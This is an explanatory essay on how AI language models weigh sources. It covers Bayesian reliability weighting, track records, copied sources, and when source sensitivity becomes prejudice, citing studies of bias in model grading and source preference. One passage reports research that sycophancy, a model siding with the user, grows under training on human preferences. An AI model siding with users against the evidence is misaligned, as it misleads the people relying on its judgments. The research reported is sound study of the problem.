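# Source credibility and prejudice in the judgments of AI models

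## What does a model do when it weighs a source?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often read and judge text they didn't write, including web pages, student essays, job applications and the output of other programs. Often a model also has some information about who produced the text, from a name, a web address or a remark in the prompt (the text that a user or developer gives the model). That information can, and sometimes should, change the model's judgment, much as it changes people's.

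In one invented case, a driver asks a model whether a bridge is closed. The model searches the web and finds that the regional road agency lists the bridge as closed, while an anonymous social media account says it is open. The model relies on the agency's listing and suggests another route. In a second invented case, a teacher asks a model to mark an essay out of 100, and it gives 82. The teacher resubmits the same essay, adding only a line about the author's nationality, and the model gives it 76.

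Both cases are examples of *source sensitivity*, which means any change in a model's judgment caused by the stated source, whether or not it is justified. Only the change in the bridge case looks justified, since road agencies tend to know which bridges are closed. The writer's nationality gives the marker no information about an essay it can read in full, so the lost six points look like *prejudice*. Prejudice roughly means giving a source more or less credit because of its identity, when its reliability does not justify the difference and contrary evidence does not correct it.

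Experiments have tested situations close to both cases. In *Whose Facts Win?* (2026), Schuster, Gautam and Markert gave 13 models pairs of conflicting facts about fictional people, buildings and events, with made-up sources attached. Overall, the models favoured government bodies over newspapers, and newspapers over private individuals and social media users, but repeating a claim from a weak source could reverse the preference. *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (2025) describes the closest match to the essay case, a study in which Warr had ChatGPT 3.5 score identical writing samples and varied only the description of the pupil. Samples got lower scores when the description mentioned a low-income background or an under-performing public school. That model is several generations old, and Warr varied race, class and school type, not nationality.

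### Testimony, reliability and belief

Philosophers use the word *testimony* for anything one person tells another, in or out of court. A bridge closure notice on a web page, for example, is testimony. Its *claim* is that the bridge is closed, and its *source* is the person, group, outlet, website or AI system that the claim is attributed to. The attribution can be wrong, since anyone can type an agency's name above a false notice.

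A source's *reliability* is the probability that it is right about claims of a given kind. Its *track record* is the list of its past claims of that kind, each checked against the truth. If the agency has posted 200 closure notices and 198 were correct, the track record suggests a reliability of about 99%. Reliability is defined for each kind of claim because a source can be much better on some subjects than others, and one overall figure would average them together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* gives the example of friends who speak truly about their own taste in music but much less reliably about politics. Similarly, the agency might be excellent on closures but very unreliable about when the repairs will end.

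A *probability* is a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how likely something is. A model's *prior* is its belief before it sees the evidence, and its *posterior* is its belief afterward. If the bridge closes on one day in ten, the model's prior that it is closed should be 0.1, or 10%. If the agency is right 99% of the time, on open days as well as closed ones, a closure notice should raise this to a posterior of about 92%, according to Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability.

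Researchers often measure such movements in *log-odds*, the logarithm of p/(1−p), where p is the probability. A probability of 10% has log-odds of about −2.2 and 92% has about +2.4, so the agency's notice moves the belief by 4.6. The same evidence produces the same step in log-odds wherever the belief starts. From a prior of 50%, which has log-odds of 0, a step of 4.6 leads to 99%. That is a rise of 49 percentage points rather than 82, though the notice is equally strong evidence in both cases. *Source weighting* means setting the size of the step according to the source's reliability.

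A model judging an anonymous account has no track record to consult, and philosophers disagree about what a person should do in that position. Reductionists hold that a hearer needs positive reasons to think a speaker reliable, and that these reasons cannot themselves rest on more testimony. Otherwise, they argue, it would be fine to believe a random blogger as long as there was no evidence against the blog. Non-reductionists hold that hearers may believe what people tell them unless they have a reason for doubt. They point to the traveller who asks a stranger for directions and seems justified in following them. They also worry about circularity, because a hearer who checks Alice's word against Bill's must then check Bill's, and few people can verify much history or medicine for themselves. A language model is arguably in a worse position than the traveller, since nearly everything it has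 learned came from text that somebody else wrote.

### Truth, quality and agreement

The judgments discussed so far are about whether a claim is true. Models also judge whether a text is good and whether they agree with an opinion, and the source affects each kind of judgment differently.

For truth, the source can be real evidence. The driver's model cannot inspect the bridge, and the agency's reliability stands in for the inspection.

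Quality can be judged from the text itself. Whether an essay has a clear thesis, or an argument has a valid form, does not depend on who wrote it. Scientific reviewing is more complicated, because a reviewer can assess a paper's reasoning directly but has to trust that the authors ran the experiment as described. Deciding whether to trust them is a judgment of truth within the judgment of quality. The authors' track record may reasonably affect that decision, but it does not justify a higher mark for the reasoning.

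A marker can also react to a writer's background without any label, because the writing itself can reveal it. *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias* (2025) reports that when GPT-4o did guess writers' first-language background from their essays, it was right 75% to 87% of the time. In some sets of essays, its scoring errors for non-native speakers were larger when it had guessed correctly. *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (Jadhav, 2026) found that grammar errors, informal language or non-native phrasing changed the marks for essays even though the content was equally correct. *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (2026) found that among 12,100 English-test essays, writers with European first languages scored higher than writers with East Asian ones within the same proficiency band.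 A real difference in the writing may explain part of that gap. These effects may be unfair, but they are not source sensitivity in the sense above, and removing the author's name would not eliminate them.

Agreement is the least clear of the three judgments. A friend's word is enough for believing that a taco truck is open. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on testimony notes that it is far less clear whether a friend's word can justify believing that eating the meat is wrong, or that the mural on the truck is beautiful. According to its *Notes to Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, pessimists think something is wrong with taking moral views from others at all, while optimists think moral testimony is no more suspect than any other kind. If the pessimists are right, the source of an opinion should have little effect on whether a model agrees with it.

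Naming a source can change how far a model agrees with a statement. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, asked four models to rate their agreement with 4,800 statements on 24 social and political topics. The models rated each statement once in a *blind condition*, with no stated source, and again under nine different stated authors. All four agreed less, on average, with statements attributed to "a person from China" than with those attributed to "a person". The topics ranged from the origin of the COVID-19 pandemic, a question of fact, to Taiwan's sovereignty, which largely is not. A rating of agreement can therefore mix all three judgments, which makes a drop in it harder to interpret than a drop in an essay's mark.

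### Where models make these judgments

Companies now routinely place models between users and search engines, news sites and shops. As Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026) point out in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, the model then decides which retrieved information reaches the user. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) had 12 models search the web for products, hotels and scholarly papers. Every model preferred some websites to others, even among items that met the same requirements.

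Models judge quality when they grade work or review scientific papers. *Style over Substance?* (2026) lists known biases in paper review towards authors' affiliation, seniority and publication history. *Prestige over merit* (2025) audits models for these biases, and *Need or Reputation?* (2026) looks at region, national income and academic status when models act as gatekeepers. According to the University of Zurich's account of Germani and Spitale's work, a hidden reaction to an author could also do harm in content moderation, hiring and journalism.

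Models also read each other's answers. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its model Claude to behave, covers situations where Claude directs copies of itself. Under its guidance, Claude should treat what the copies send back like a search result or a document, evaluating it as information and not taking any instructions in it as commands.

### Views from the training text

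A model's judgments about sources come from its training, which has two broad stages. First, a *base model* learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. Developers then train it further on examples of good answers and on comparisons in which people or other models have picked the better of two responses.

Much of a model's ranking of sources is in place before the later training starts. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) put a sentence recommending a wrong answer in front of multiple-choice questions and measured how far it moved the model in log-odds. They did this at 13 points in the training of five families of models. In the base models, a recommendation from a stranger "who gets these things wrong almost every time" had about the same effect as a sentence that merely mentioned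 the option. A professor's recommendation moved the model about one unit further, enough to turn an even choice between two options into 73 to 27. They then picked ten contrasts, such as professor against unreliable stranger or firm wording against hesitant, and compared each base model with its finished descendants. The difference went in the same direction in 196 of 200 cases. These were mostly small models, and the measurement covers a single answer letter, with no reasoning beforehand. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that models learn to defer to professors only through training on human approval.

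*Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2023) describes a small experiment on how predicting text could produce such a ranking. The researchers trained a model on statements that linked invented aliases to famous people. Each statement opened with one of two random strings. Statements with one string always fitted the questions and answers elsewhere in the data, and statements with the other never did. The researchers then trained the model on new statements with no questions attached, and it absorbed more from those with the previously consistent string. Because the strings were meaningless, the model must have learned the difference from the data.

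Real web addresses may work like those strings. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) found that marking the useful documents, with something comparable to a domain name such as wikipedia.org, helped a model retain knowledge from a training set full of junk. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) suggests that models trained with web addresses learn to favour useful sources, but also that the addresses may only help the model sort its material, without judging quality. Topic labels helped about as much as addresses did, so the second explanation remains plausible.

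The model in Krasheninnikov and colleagues' experiment could detect agreement with the rest of its data, which is a decent stand-in for truth when the text consists of closure notices and encyclopedia articles. But where the text itself is skewed, a model can learn the skew in the same way, and *Need or Reputation?* repeats the warning that collections of web text can overrepresent dominant viewpoints. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) reports that models' credibility ratings for news outlets correlate with those of the rating site Media Bias/Fact Check, and sensibly treats this as alignment with one contested, English-centred standard.

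A model's ranking of a news outlet also doesn't simply reflect how often the outlet's name appears near favorable words. Khan and colleagues counted how often outlets appeared alongside the phrase "journalistic standards" in ten large text collections. Fox News had high counts but the models ranked it low, while CNN and the BBC had low counts and ranked high. The researchers leave open what causes the rankings.

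### Views from later training and from the prompt

Later training can widen or narrow the gaps between sources in the ranking. In three of the families that Yao and colleagues studied, it raised the professor's word from about one unit above a bare mention to between two and four. In the Llama 3.1 family, it barely changed the professor's position. Khan and colleagues likewise found markedly different preferences in two models with the same Llama base but different later training.

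Song and colleagues show how training can create a preference where none existed. They invented shops with names like Kelto and Varnis and trained three models to choose the product that better met a request. The right choice depended only on the products, but in one version of the training a certain shop's name appeared on the better product 80% of the time. When the models were tested on pairs of equally suitable products, they picked that shop in 70% to 75% of pairs, up from about half before training. When the shop had the better product only 20% of the time in training, they picked it in 24% to 29% of pairs. The name was a useful clue in training, and the models kept following it in the test, where it was no help. In the same way, a habit that helps the driver at the bridge could lose the student six points. Training can also remove a preference. Amazon had won up to 63% of such pairs,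 and balanced training brought that back to about 50%.

Training on human approval can lead a model to favour the user over other sources. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) cites evidence that some forms of *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to side with the user, grow stronger when training relies on human preferences, perhaps because people prefer answers that agree with them. Rewards can also teach a model to follow an uninformative source. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) rewarded a small artificial model for following hints from both an informative and an uninformative source. It learned to follow both, though it followed the informative one more. The people and models that compare answers for training also have their own preferences about citations. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) found that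 human judges of scientific answers preferred fewer but more varied citations, while some models had stronger preferences about citations than people did, even though the models couldn't open the sources.

Developers can also write down views about sources. In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic says that Claude may reasonably trust a well-established programming tool unless there is clear evidence of a fault, and should be sceptical of low-quality websites.

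Finally, a model's view of a source can come from the prompt, which might call someone a professor or report a shop's prices. The prompt's effect varies. Khan and colleagues told models not to favour any news source when choosing articles, but the models' preferences hardly weakened and in some cases grew. Song and colleagues tried two instructions on models choosing between a preferred and a less preferred shop. Telling the models that a shop's web address had nothing to do with its prices had almost no effect, but telling them that the less preferred shop was usually cheap cut the preferred shop's share by 7 to 23 percentage points, depending on the model.

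## How much should a source's word count?

In the bridge example, a notice from a 99% reliable agency raised a 10% belief to 92%. The rule behind that figure applies to any *hearer*, meaning a person or language model that receives a report.

### The weight of one report

Suppose a source is asked whether a claim is true and answers correctly with probability r, whichever answer is right. It says yes with probability r if the claim is true, and by mistake with probability 1−r if the claim is false. The *likelihood ratio*, r/(1−r), measures how many times more probable a yes is if the claim is true than if it is false. For a source that is right 80% of the time, the ratio is 0.8/0.2, or 4.

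Under Bayes' rule, the hearer multiplies the prior odds by this ratio. If the hearer starts with a belief of 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, a yes from the 80% source raises the odds to 4 to 9, a probability of 31%. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so the report adds log(r/(1−r)) to the hearer's log-odds. Here that is log 4, or 1.39 in natural logarithms.

A source with 50% reliability has a ratio of 1 and a step of 0, because it is no more accurate than a coin toss. Below 50%, the step is negative. If a source is right only 20% of the time, its yes should lower a 50% belief to 20%. *Formal models of source reliability* (Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn, 2020) gives the example of an instrument whose scale is reversed, so that it reads hot when the temperature is cold. Someone who knows about the reversal can learn as much from it as from an instrument with a correct scale.

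A source's answer counts for more when a question has more options, as long as the source's errors fall evenly on the wrong ones, because it is then less likely to name any particular option by mistake. If there are n options and the source is right with probability r, it names each wrong option with probability (1−r)/(n−1). Dividing r by this gives the likelihood ratio for the option it names, so the step in log-odds is log((n−1)r/(1−r)). With four options, a source that is right 70% of the time names each wrong option 10% of the time. The ratio is 0.7/0.1, or 7, which raises a 25% belief in the named option to 70%. On a yes/no question, the same reliability gives a ratio of only 2.3.

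| Reliability | Step on a yes/no question | Step with four options |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −2.20 | −1.10 |
| 25% | −1.10 | 0 |
| 50% | 0 | +1.10 |
| 70% | +0.85 | +1.95 |
| 90% | +2.20 | +3.30 |
| 99% | +4.60 | +5.69 |

A source that is right 25% of the time is no more accurate than random guessing when there are four options, but is worth contradicting when there are two. Contradicting a source is less useful with four options. If a source that is right 10% of the time names option A, belief in A should fall from 25% to 10%, but belief in each of the other three options should rise only to 30%.

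The steps, measured in log-odds, add up across sources if the sources make their mistakes independently. If two sources with 70% reliability say the bridge is open and one with 90% reliability says it is closed, the single source outweighs the other two, by 2.20 to 1.69. A hearer who started out undecided should end up 62% confident that the bridge is closed. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, credit Nitzan and Paroush with showing in 1982 that no other way of combining independent yes/no votes is right more often, if both answers are equally likely beforehand. Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, proved the corresponding result for questions with more than two options. They then combined answers from several language models, estimating each model's accuracy from how the models' answers agreed, and consistently beat a simple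 majority vote.

Errors are often not spread evenly across the wrong answers. People who don't know Australia's capital mostly say Sydney. Suppose a source is right 70% of the time on a four-option question, and 80% of its mistakes on this one would be Sydney. Its answer of Sydney then favours Sydney over Canberra by only 2.9 to 1, rather than the 7 to 1 that evenly spread errors would give. Ai and colleagues avoid the problem by shuffling the answer labels at random, which suits a program that sees only the labels. A hearer who can read the answers should allow for popular mistakes.

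Sometimes a source reports evidence and leaves the conclusion to the hearer, as when a doctor passes on a blood result without a diagnosis. *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (Arnold, Calvo and colleagues, 2026) works out how much such a report should count, using two urns of red and blue chips. Suppose 70% of the chips are red in the "red" urn and 30% in the "blue" urn. A hearer who personally draws a red chip has evidence of 7 to 3 for the red urn, which raises its log-odds by 0.85. If someone else draws the chip and reports its colour truthfully 80% of the time, a report of "red" has a probability of 0.62 if the urn is the red one (0.7×0.8 + 0.3×0.2) and 0.38 if it is the blue one, so it raises the log-odds by only 0.49. Even if one urn held only red chips and the other only blue, the report could not raise the log-odds by more than log(0.8/0.2), or 1.39.

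A reporter with 60% reliability still moves the hearer by 0.16 in the 70/30 game. *Declining a report* means treating it as carrying no information, or setting the reporter's reliability at exactly 50%. This differs from partly distrusting the reporter, and it is correct only if the reporter is no more accurate than a coin toss.

### Learning reliability from a track record

Hearers rarely know r, so they estimate it from a track record. The usual method starts with a *Beta distribution*, which spreads the hearer's belief over all reliabilities from 0 to 1. Its shape depends on two numbers, a and b, which work like counts of right and wrong claims from before the record starts. If the source then gets k out of m claims right, the hearer adds k to a and m−k to b. The estimated reliability becomes (a+k)/(a+b+m).

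Setting a and b to 1 makes every reliability equally likely at the start. The estimate is then (k+1)/(m+2), which is known as *Laplace's rule*. A source that was right 8 times out of 10 gets 9/12, or 0.75, a little below the raw share of 0.8. Its word then has a weight of log(9/3), or 1.10, compared with 1.39 using the raw share.

The correction matters most when the record is short. A source that has made one claim and got it right has a raw share of 100%, so its step would be infinite and its next report would make the hearer certain. Laplace's rule lowers the share to 67% and the step to 0.69. Hearers should also be cautious because a good record can come from luck. About one in 18 people who guess by tossing a coin will get at least 8 out of 10 right, so among a hundred guessers, a hearer should expect to find five or six who look like experts.

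Berend and Kontorovich simulated groups of five experts whose reliabilities they drew at random. Voting weights from the Beta method did best at every length of record. Weights computed from each expert's raw share of correct predictions at first did worse than a much cruder rule, which weighted each expert by how far that share exceeded one half. The raw-share weights overtook the cruder rule after about 60 checked predictions per expert.

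Two track records can also give the same estimate of a source's reliability and deserve different treatment. Under Laplace's rule, a source that was right 2 times out of 2 and one that was right 8 times out of 10 both get an estimate of 0.75. If each source then makes a mistake, the first estimate falls to 0.60 and the second only to 0.69.

Hearers often know something about a source before they see its record. Somebody who has found road agencies to be good in general might start with a=18 and b=2, an expected reliability of 90%. One right claim from a new agency then raises the estimate to 90.5%, and one wrong claim lowers it to 86%. A record of 8 out of 10 leaves this hearer at 87%, against 75% for a hearer who started with no view. After 80 out of 100, they are at 82% and 79%, so a long record largely removes the difference. (A starting figure based on the average of some group the source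 belongs to raises questions of prejudice as well as of statistics.)

The road agency in the bridge example had 198 correct notices out of 200. By Laplace's rule its reliability is 98.5%, slightly under the 99% used earlier, so its notice should raise a 10% belief to 88% rather than 92%. The choice of method still matters with 200 checked claims because small changes in reliability have a large effect when reliability is close to 100%.

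### Subject, honesty and slant

A source's record on one subject is weaker evidence of its reliability on another. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) describes an experiment on whether language models carry trust across subjects. In a fictional village, one informant has forecast the river level correctly in 18 weeks out of 20 and another in 10. The models then judge claims about other matters, such as whether a recurring fever comes from the state of the goat pens or from burial-ground spirits. Laplace's rule gives the first informant an 86% chance of being right about the river and the second 50%, but neither figure directly applies to fevers. A hearer could give the river record less weight. If each forecast counts as a quarter of a claim about fevers, for example, the first informant's chance of being right about fevers is 79%. The right weight depends on the empirical question of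 how often people who forecast rivers well also understand disease.

A source also has to be willing to say what it knows. Harris, Hahn and colleagues (2015), in *The Appeal to Expert Opinion*, therefore represent an expert's competence and trustworthiness separately in a *Bayesian network*, a diagram of which facts affect the probability of which others. A single reliability figure would hide the difference between an honest but careless source, which makes mistakes in both directions, and a dishonest one, which tends to make them in whichever direction suits it.

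A 2003 account of testimony by the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann can be used to calculate the effect of such a slant. In the basic version, a source is either fully reliable or unconnected to the truth. An unconnected source says yes with a fixed probability, which can be high or low. In an invented example, a woman is selling a used car, and the buyer thinks it 50% likely that she will simply tell the truth about its condition. Otherwise, she will say the car is sound 90% of the time, whether or not it is.

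- If she says the car is sound, the probability of hearing this is 0.95 for a sound car (0.5 + 0.5×0.9) and 0.45 for a faulty one. The ratio is 2.1, which takes an even belief that the car is sound to 68%.
- If she says it is faulty, the probability of hearing this is 0.55 for a faulty car and 0.05 for a sound one. The ratio is 11, and an even belief that the car is faulty goes to 92%.

Testimony against the speaker's interest counts for more because a slanted source seldom gives it without good reason. Without the slant, both answers would have had a ratio of 3. But the calculation depends on the buyer being right about the seller's interest. If the seller has just had a better offer and wants this buyer to leave, the buyer no longer has the usual reason to believe her about the fault.

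### Sources that copy one another

If three independent sources, each 80% reliable, all say yes, their combined likelihood ratio is 4×4×4, or 64, which raises a 50% belief to 98%. If two of them merely repeat the first, the hearer's belief should rise only to 80%. A website that copies whatever another one publishes would have repeated the claim whether or not it was true, so its own likelihood ratio is 1.

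*Data Fusion* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2015) uses five databases that list the employers of five researchers to show how copying can distort a majority vote. A majority vote among the first three databases is right about four researchers and tied on the fifth, Carey. Weighting the databases by reliability can break the tie. If the three are right 97%, 60% and 40% of the time, and there are five possible wrong employers, the first database's answer for Carey has a 92% probability of being correct. But the fourth and fifth databases copy from the third, which has several errors, so a majority vote among all five is wrong about three of the five researchers.

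Shared mistakes are much stronger evidence of copying than shared correct answers, since good sources agree on the truth anyway. Suppose two databases are each right 80% of the time, and every question has five equally likely wrong answers. If they work independently, they will give the same wrong answer to 0.8% of questions (0.2×0.2/5). If one copies everything from the other, they will do so on 20%. A shared mistake is therefore 25 times as likely if one database copies the other, while a shared correct answer is only 1.25 times as likely. But spotting mistakes requires knowing the right answers, which the databases are supposed to supply. Dong and colleagues handle this circularity by repeatedly estimating the answers, the reliabilities and the copying in turn.

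Copying is often partial. A site might copy most of its entries, check some of them and add a few of its own, so discarding it completely would waste information. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (2009) points out that some sources, especially in politics, deliberately contradict another source instead of copying it. Under simple vote counting, they cancel that source's vote without contributing any evidence.

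### When the claim changes trust in the source

So far, the hearer has judged the source before the claim, but an implausible claim can also reasonably count against whoever makes it. Merdes and colleagues describe a woman named Anna, who believes that vaccinating children does not cause autism and sees a distant acquaintance claim on social media that it does. It seems reasonable for her to trust the acquaintance less as a source, and also to become more confident in the claim if she had thought the acquaintance very reliable.

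In Bovens and Hartmann's account, a single report can change both the hearer's belief in a claim and their trust in its source. Suppose a hearer thinks a claim is 10% likely to be true and the source is 50% likely to be fully reliable, and assumes that an unreliable source answers by coin toss. When the source asserts the claim, the hearer's belief in it rises from 10% to 25%, and trust in the source falls from 50% to 17%. If the hearer had initially thought the claim 90% likely, the same report would have raised trust in the source to 64%.

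The philosopher Erik Olsson's 2011 account replaces the two types of source with a full range, from one that always lies to one that is always right. If the hearer who gave the claim a 10% chance starts with an average trust of 67%, spread as Merdes and colleagues assume, the source's word raises that chance to 18% and lowers the hearer's trust to 55%. People seem to reason in a similar way. Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch found that participants revised their view of a source after it backed an unlikely hypothesis, and that the revisions supported Bovens and Hartmann's account. *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) also treats source and message as influencing each other.

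This kind of updating is sensible if the hearer's initial beliefs are good. If a blog reports particles travelling faster than light, a physicist should trust the blog less. But if the hearer is wrong, the same rule lowers their trust in sources that are right and could have corrected them. Suppose a source makes three unrelated claims, all true, and the hearer thinks each is only 10% likely. Under Bovens and Hartmann's rule, trust in the source drops from 50% to 17%, then to 4%, and then below 1%. If the hearer had been able to check each claim, trust would have risen to 67%, 80% and 89%.

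A formula in *Towards Group Learning* (2022) shows how large the distortion can be. If a judge is right with probability j and an expert with probability e, and their errors on yes/no questions are independent, they agree with probability je + (1−j)(1−e). A judge who uses agreement to measure competence will mistake this number for the expert's reliability. An expert who is right 90% of the time then looks 58% reliable to a judge who is right 60% of the time, and gets about a seventh of the weight they deserve. To a judge who is right only 30% of the time, the same expert looks 34% reliable, which is worse than chance. That judge would rate a source that is right 30% of the time at 58%, well above the expert.

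Merdes and colleagues tested both accounts in simulations. A hearer received ten reports on a single claim and updated its trust after each one, and the researchers compared its final belief with the truth. Hearers that revised their trust were hardly more accurate than a hearer that kept it fixed at about two-thirds. Hearers following either account failed to identify a source that lied consistently. A hearer that starts with mild trust treats the first lie as evidence for the false claim, and then treats further lies as confirmation. Telling the hearers how often claims of this kind were true helped somewhat with unreliable sources, but did not reliably help in all cases.

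These results favour what Merdes and colleagues call outcome-based estimates, which compare a source's past reports with what happened. The makers of a pregnancy test can measure its reliability this way because it eventually becomes clear who was pregnant. Many political and historical claims are never checked this way. In those cases, a hearer could at least avoid heavily discounting a source because of beliefs that nobody has checked either.

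People with no bias about a claim can still come to disagree about it if they trust its source to different degrees. Two hearers might both start at 50% on a claim, with one thinking a newspaper 80% reliable and the other 30%. When the newspaper asserts the claim, the first goes to 80% and the second to 30%. A growing disagreement is therefore not enough to show that either side is reasoning badly. In *The role of source reliability in belief polarisation*, Henderson and Gebharter explore when such differences in trust produce lasting polarisation in Bayesian models.

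### What remains once the argument is available

In his essay "Argument Screens Off Authority" (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI, argues that a hearer who fully understands a speaker's reasons has little left to learn from the speaker's credentials. He imagines a famous geologist and a teenage delinquent making equally surprising claims about rocks. If neither gives reasons, the geologist deserves far more belief. If both give full technical arguments that are equally good, with references that check out, most of the geologist's advantage disappears. But when one speaker has a good argument and the other a bad one, learning that they have the same credentials does not close the gap between them.

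A true claim tends to have good evidence and arguments behind it, which lead experts to believe it, so an expert's opinion is a sign that good arguments exist. Once the hearer has the arguments, the opinion is redundant, and the arguments are said to *screen off* the opinion. In Yudkowsky's example, a sprinkler runs for 10% of the night and leaves the pavement slippery 90% of the time it is on. Someone who knows only that it is night should put the chance of slippery pavement at 9%. If they learn that the sprinkler is on, they should raise their estimate to 90%, and the fact that it is night no longer affects it.

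Yudkowsky accepts that authority never becomes completely irrelevant. Experts are more likely to know about counterevidence that an argument leaves out, and some steps rest on judgment that takes decades to acquire. The principle also applies only when the hearer can follow the argument. Technical language the hearer cannot assess is just another assertion, so its value depends on who is speaking.

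The better a reviewer is at checking a piece of work, the less the author's reputation should count. Suppose two mathematicians each submit a proof, and one's proofs are sound 95% of the time while the other's are sound 50% of the time. A reviewer who tells sound proofs from unsound ones with 80% accuracy, and judges both sound, should be about 99% confident in the first and 80% confident in the second. A reviewer with 99.9% accuracy who also judges both sound should be at least 99.9% confident in each, so knowing the author adds almost nothing. Language models likewise have more reason to consider credentials when they are bad at checking the work.

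Omissions are harder to deal with. A lobbyist's report may contain only true statements and valid reasoning, yet leave out three studies that contradict its conclusion. A reader who checks every line will find nothing wrong. The source's slant is still relevant because it gives the reader a reason to look for what is missing.

### Expert opinion and personal attacks

Textbooks on reasoning have traditionally listed the *ad hominem* argument, which attacks a claim by attacking the person who makes it, as a fallacy, often alongside appeals to authority. *Argument Content and Argument Source* (Hahn, Harris and Corner, 2009) instead combines an argument's source and content in a single likelihood ratio, which is the probability of a report if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Each of these probabilities is an average of the report's probability from a reliable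 source and from an unreliable one, weighted by how likely the source is to be reliable.

An unreliable source can move belief only so far, however impressive its evidence sounds. If a source is 60% likely to be fully reliable and otherwise answers by coin toss, it is right 80% of the time. Even a report of conclusive proof from that source should not raise a 50% belief above 80%. The difference a good source makes also depends on the strength of the message.

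Hahn and colleagues tested this interaction in two experiments. In the first, 97 school students read short dialogues, including one about whether a drug was safe. The speaker cited either one experiment or fifty that had found no side effects, and had read about this evidence in either the journal *Science* or a circular email. The students rated how convinced the listener should be. Better sources and more experiments both raised the ratings, and together they raised them by more than the sum of their separate effects.

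The second experiment asked 120 undergraduates how strongly they themselves believed that an energy drink worked, before and after they read a strong, weak or very weak message about it. The message came from either a consumer watchdog or a spam email. The source made a clear difference only for the weak message. Hahn and colleagues consider this compatible with their account, but the result for the strong message fits a little less well. That message cited independent scientific tests, which a spam email could easily have invented, so one might expect the source to matter there too. With 20 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference. The two studies are decent evidence that people combine source and content, but weak evidence that they do so in the right proportions.

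What a source leaves out can also matter. Hahn and colleagues cite work on faint praise, in which a reference letter says only that a university applicant is punctual and polite. This can lower the reader's opinion of the applicant if the writer would be expected to know about the applicant's ability, since the writer would presumably have mentioned any talent. The same letter may have no effect if the writer wouldn't know.

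The argumentation theorist Douglas Walton proposed a list of critical questions for appeals to experts, which *Expert authority and ad verecundiam arguments* (2010) discusses. The questions are how credible the expert is, whether the claim falls within the expert's field, what exactly the expert said, whether the expert is personally trustworthy, whether other experts agree, and what evidence supports the claim. Most of these correspond to quantities already described. The first two concern competence on the subject, and the fourth concerns honesty. Agreement among experts adds more weight the more independently they reached their views, and the evidence sought by the last question can screen off the expert's word. Harris and colleagues turned the expert-opinion argument into a Bayesian network, and people's ratings of such arguments in two experiments broadly fitted its predictions.

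The philosopher Moti Mizrahi is more sceptical. In *Why Arguments from Expert Opinion are still Weak*, Mizrahi (2016) argues that an expert saying something does not make it significantly more likely to be true. In terms of the formula, this means the likelihood ratio of an expert's word is close to 1. That could well be true in some fields but is hard to believe in others. A general argument is unlikely to settle the question, since experts' reliability can differ greatly between, say, bridge loads and long-range political forecasts. Track records in each field would be more informative.

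Personal attacks lower the hearer's estimate of r. *Bad logic, but good statistics* (2011) defends them as a reasonable way to form a prior, which the hearer should then update with data. For example, a doctor is more likely than an accountant to give good medical advice, although the doctor may be wrong and the accountant right. In an experiment in *Discounting testimony with the argument ad hominem*, people were extremely sensitive to whether an attack was relevant to the evidence.

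Under the formula, such an attack should also have a limited effect. Suppose a witness with 80% reliability raises a juror's belief from 50% to 80%, and the juror then learns that the witness was guessing. Reliability drops to 50%, so the step drops to 0 and the juror should return to 50%. The juror should go below 50% only with evidence that the witness is wrong more often than right, or with other evidence against the claim. If the witness had handed over a video that the juror could watch and authenticate, learning that the witness was guessing would make almost no difference.

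## When does weighing a source become prejudice?

Giving a new road agency an initial reliability estimate of 90% because other road agencies have been reliable seems harmless. Estimating a stranger's reliability at 70% because of their nationality uses the same arithmetic, but most people would want to know much more before accepting it. Philosophers and economists have both tried to explain the difference.

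### Fricker's account of testimonial injustice

In *Testimonial Injustice* (2007), the philosopher Miranda Fricker describes a scene from the screenplay of *The Talented Mr Ripley*. Marge Sherwood rightly suspects Tom Ripley of murdering her fiancé. Her fiancé's father dismisses her suspicion by contrasting female intuition with facts.

Fricker thinks a hearer's one obligation is to match the credibility they give a speaker to the evidence that the speaker is telling the truth. A hearer who gives too little credibility (a *credibility deficit*) has set r too low in the formulas above, and one who gives too much (a *credibility excess*) has set it too high.

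The central case of testimonial injustice is a credibility deficit caused by prejudice about the speaker's social identity. A deficit can also come from what Fricker considers an innocent error. She imagines an ethicist who looks up a fellow academic online, finds his name under medical sciences and takes him for a medic. He is a medical ethicist, so when he criticises a theory in ethics, the ethicist gives his view less weight than she should. Fricker would not call this testimonial injustice even if the web search had been careless.

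Fricker's main example is the trial in *To Kill a Mockingbird*. Tom Robinson, a Black man in 1930s Alabama, is charged with raping a white woman. His lawyer shows that her attacker led with his left fist and that Robinson's left arm is disabled. The all-white jury convicts him anyway, and Fricker reads the jurors as sincerely believing him guilty, despite evidence that should have settled the case.

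This resistance is part of Fricker's definition of prejudice. She defines a negative identity prejudice as a widely held, disparaging association between a social group and some attribute, which resists counter-evidence because of "an ethically bad affective investment". Vinten (2025) notes that the psychologist Gordon Allport made a similar point in 1954. For Allport, a prejudgement becomes a prejudice only if a person keeps it despite new knowledge that would overturn it.

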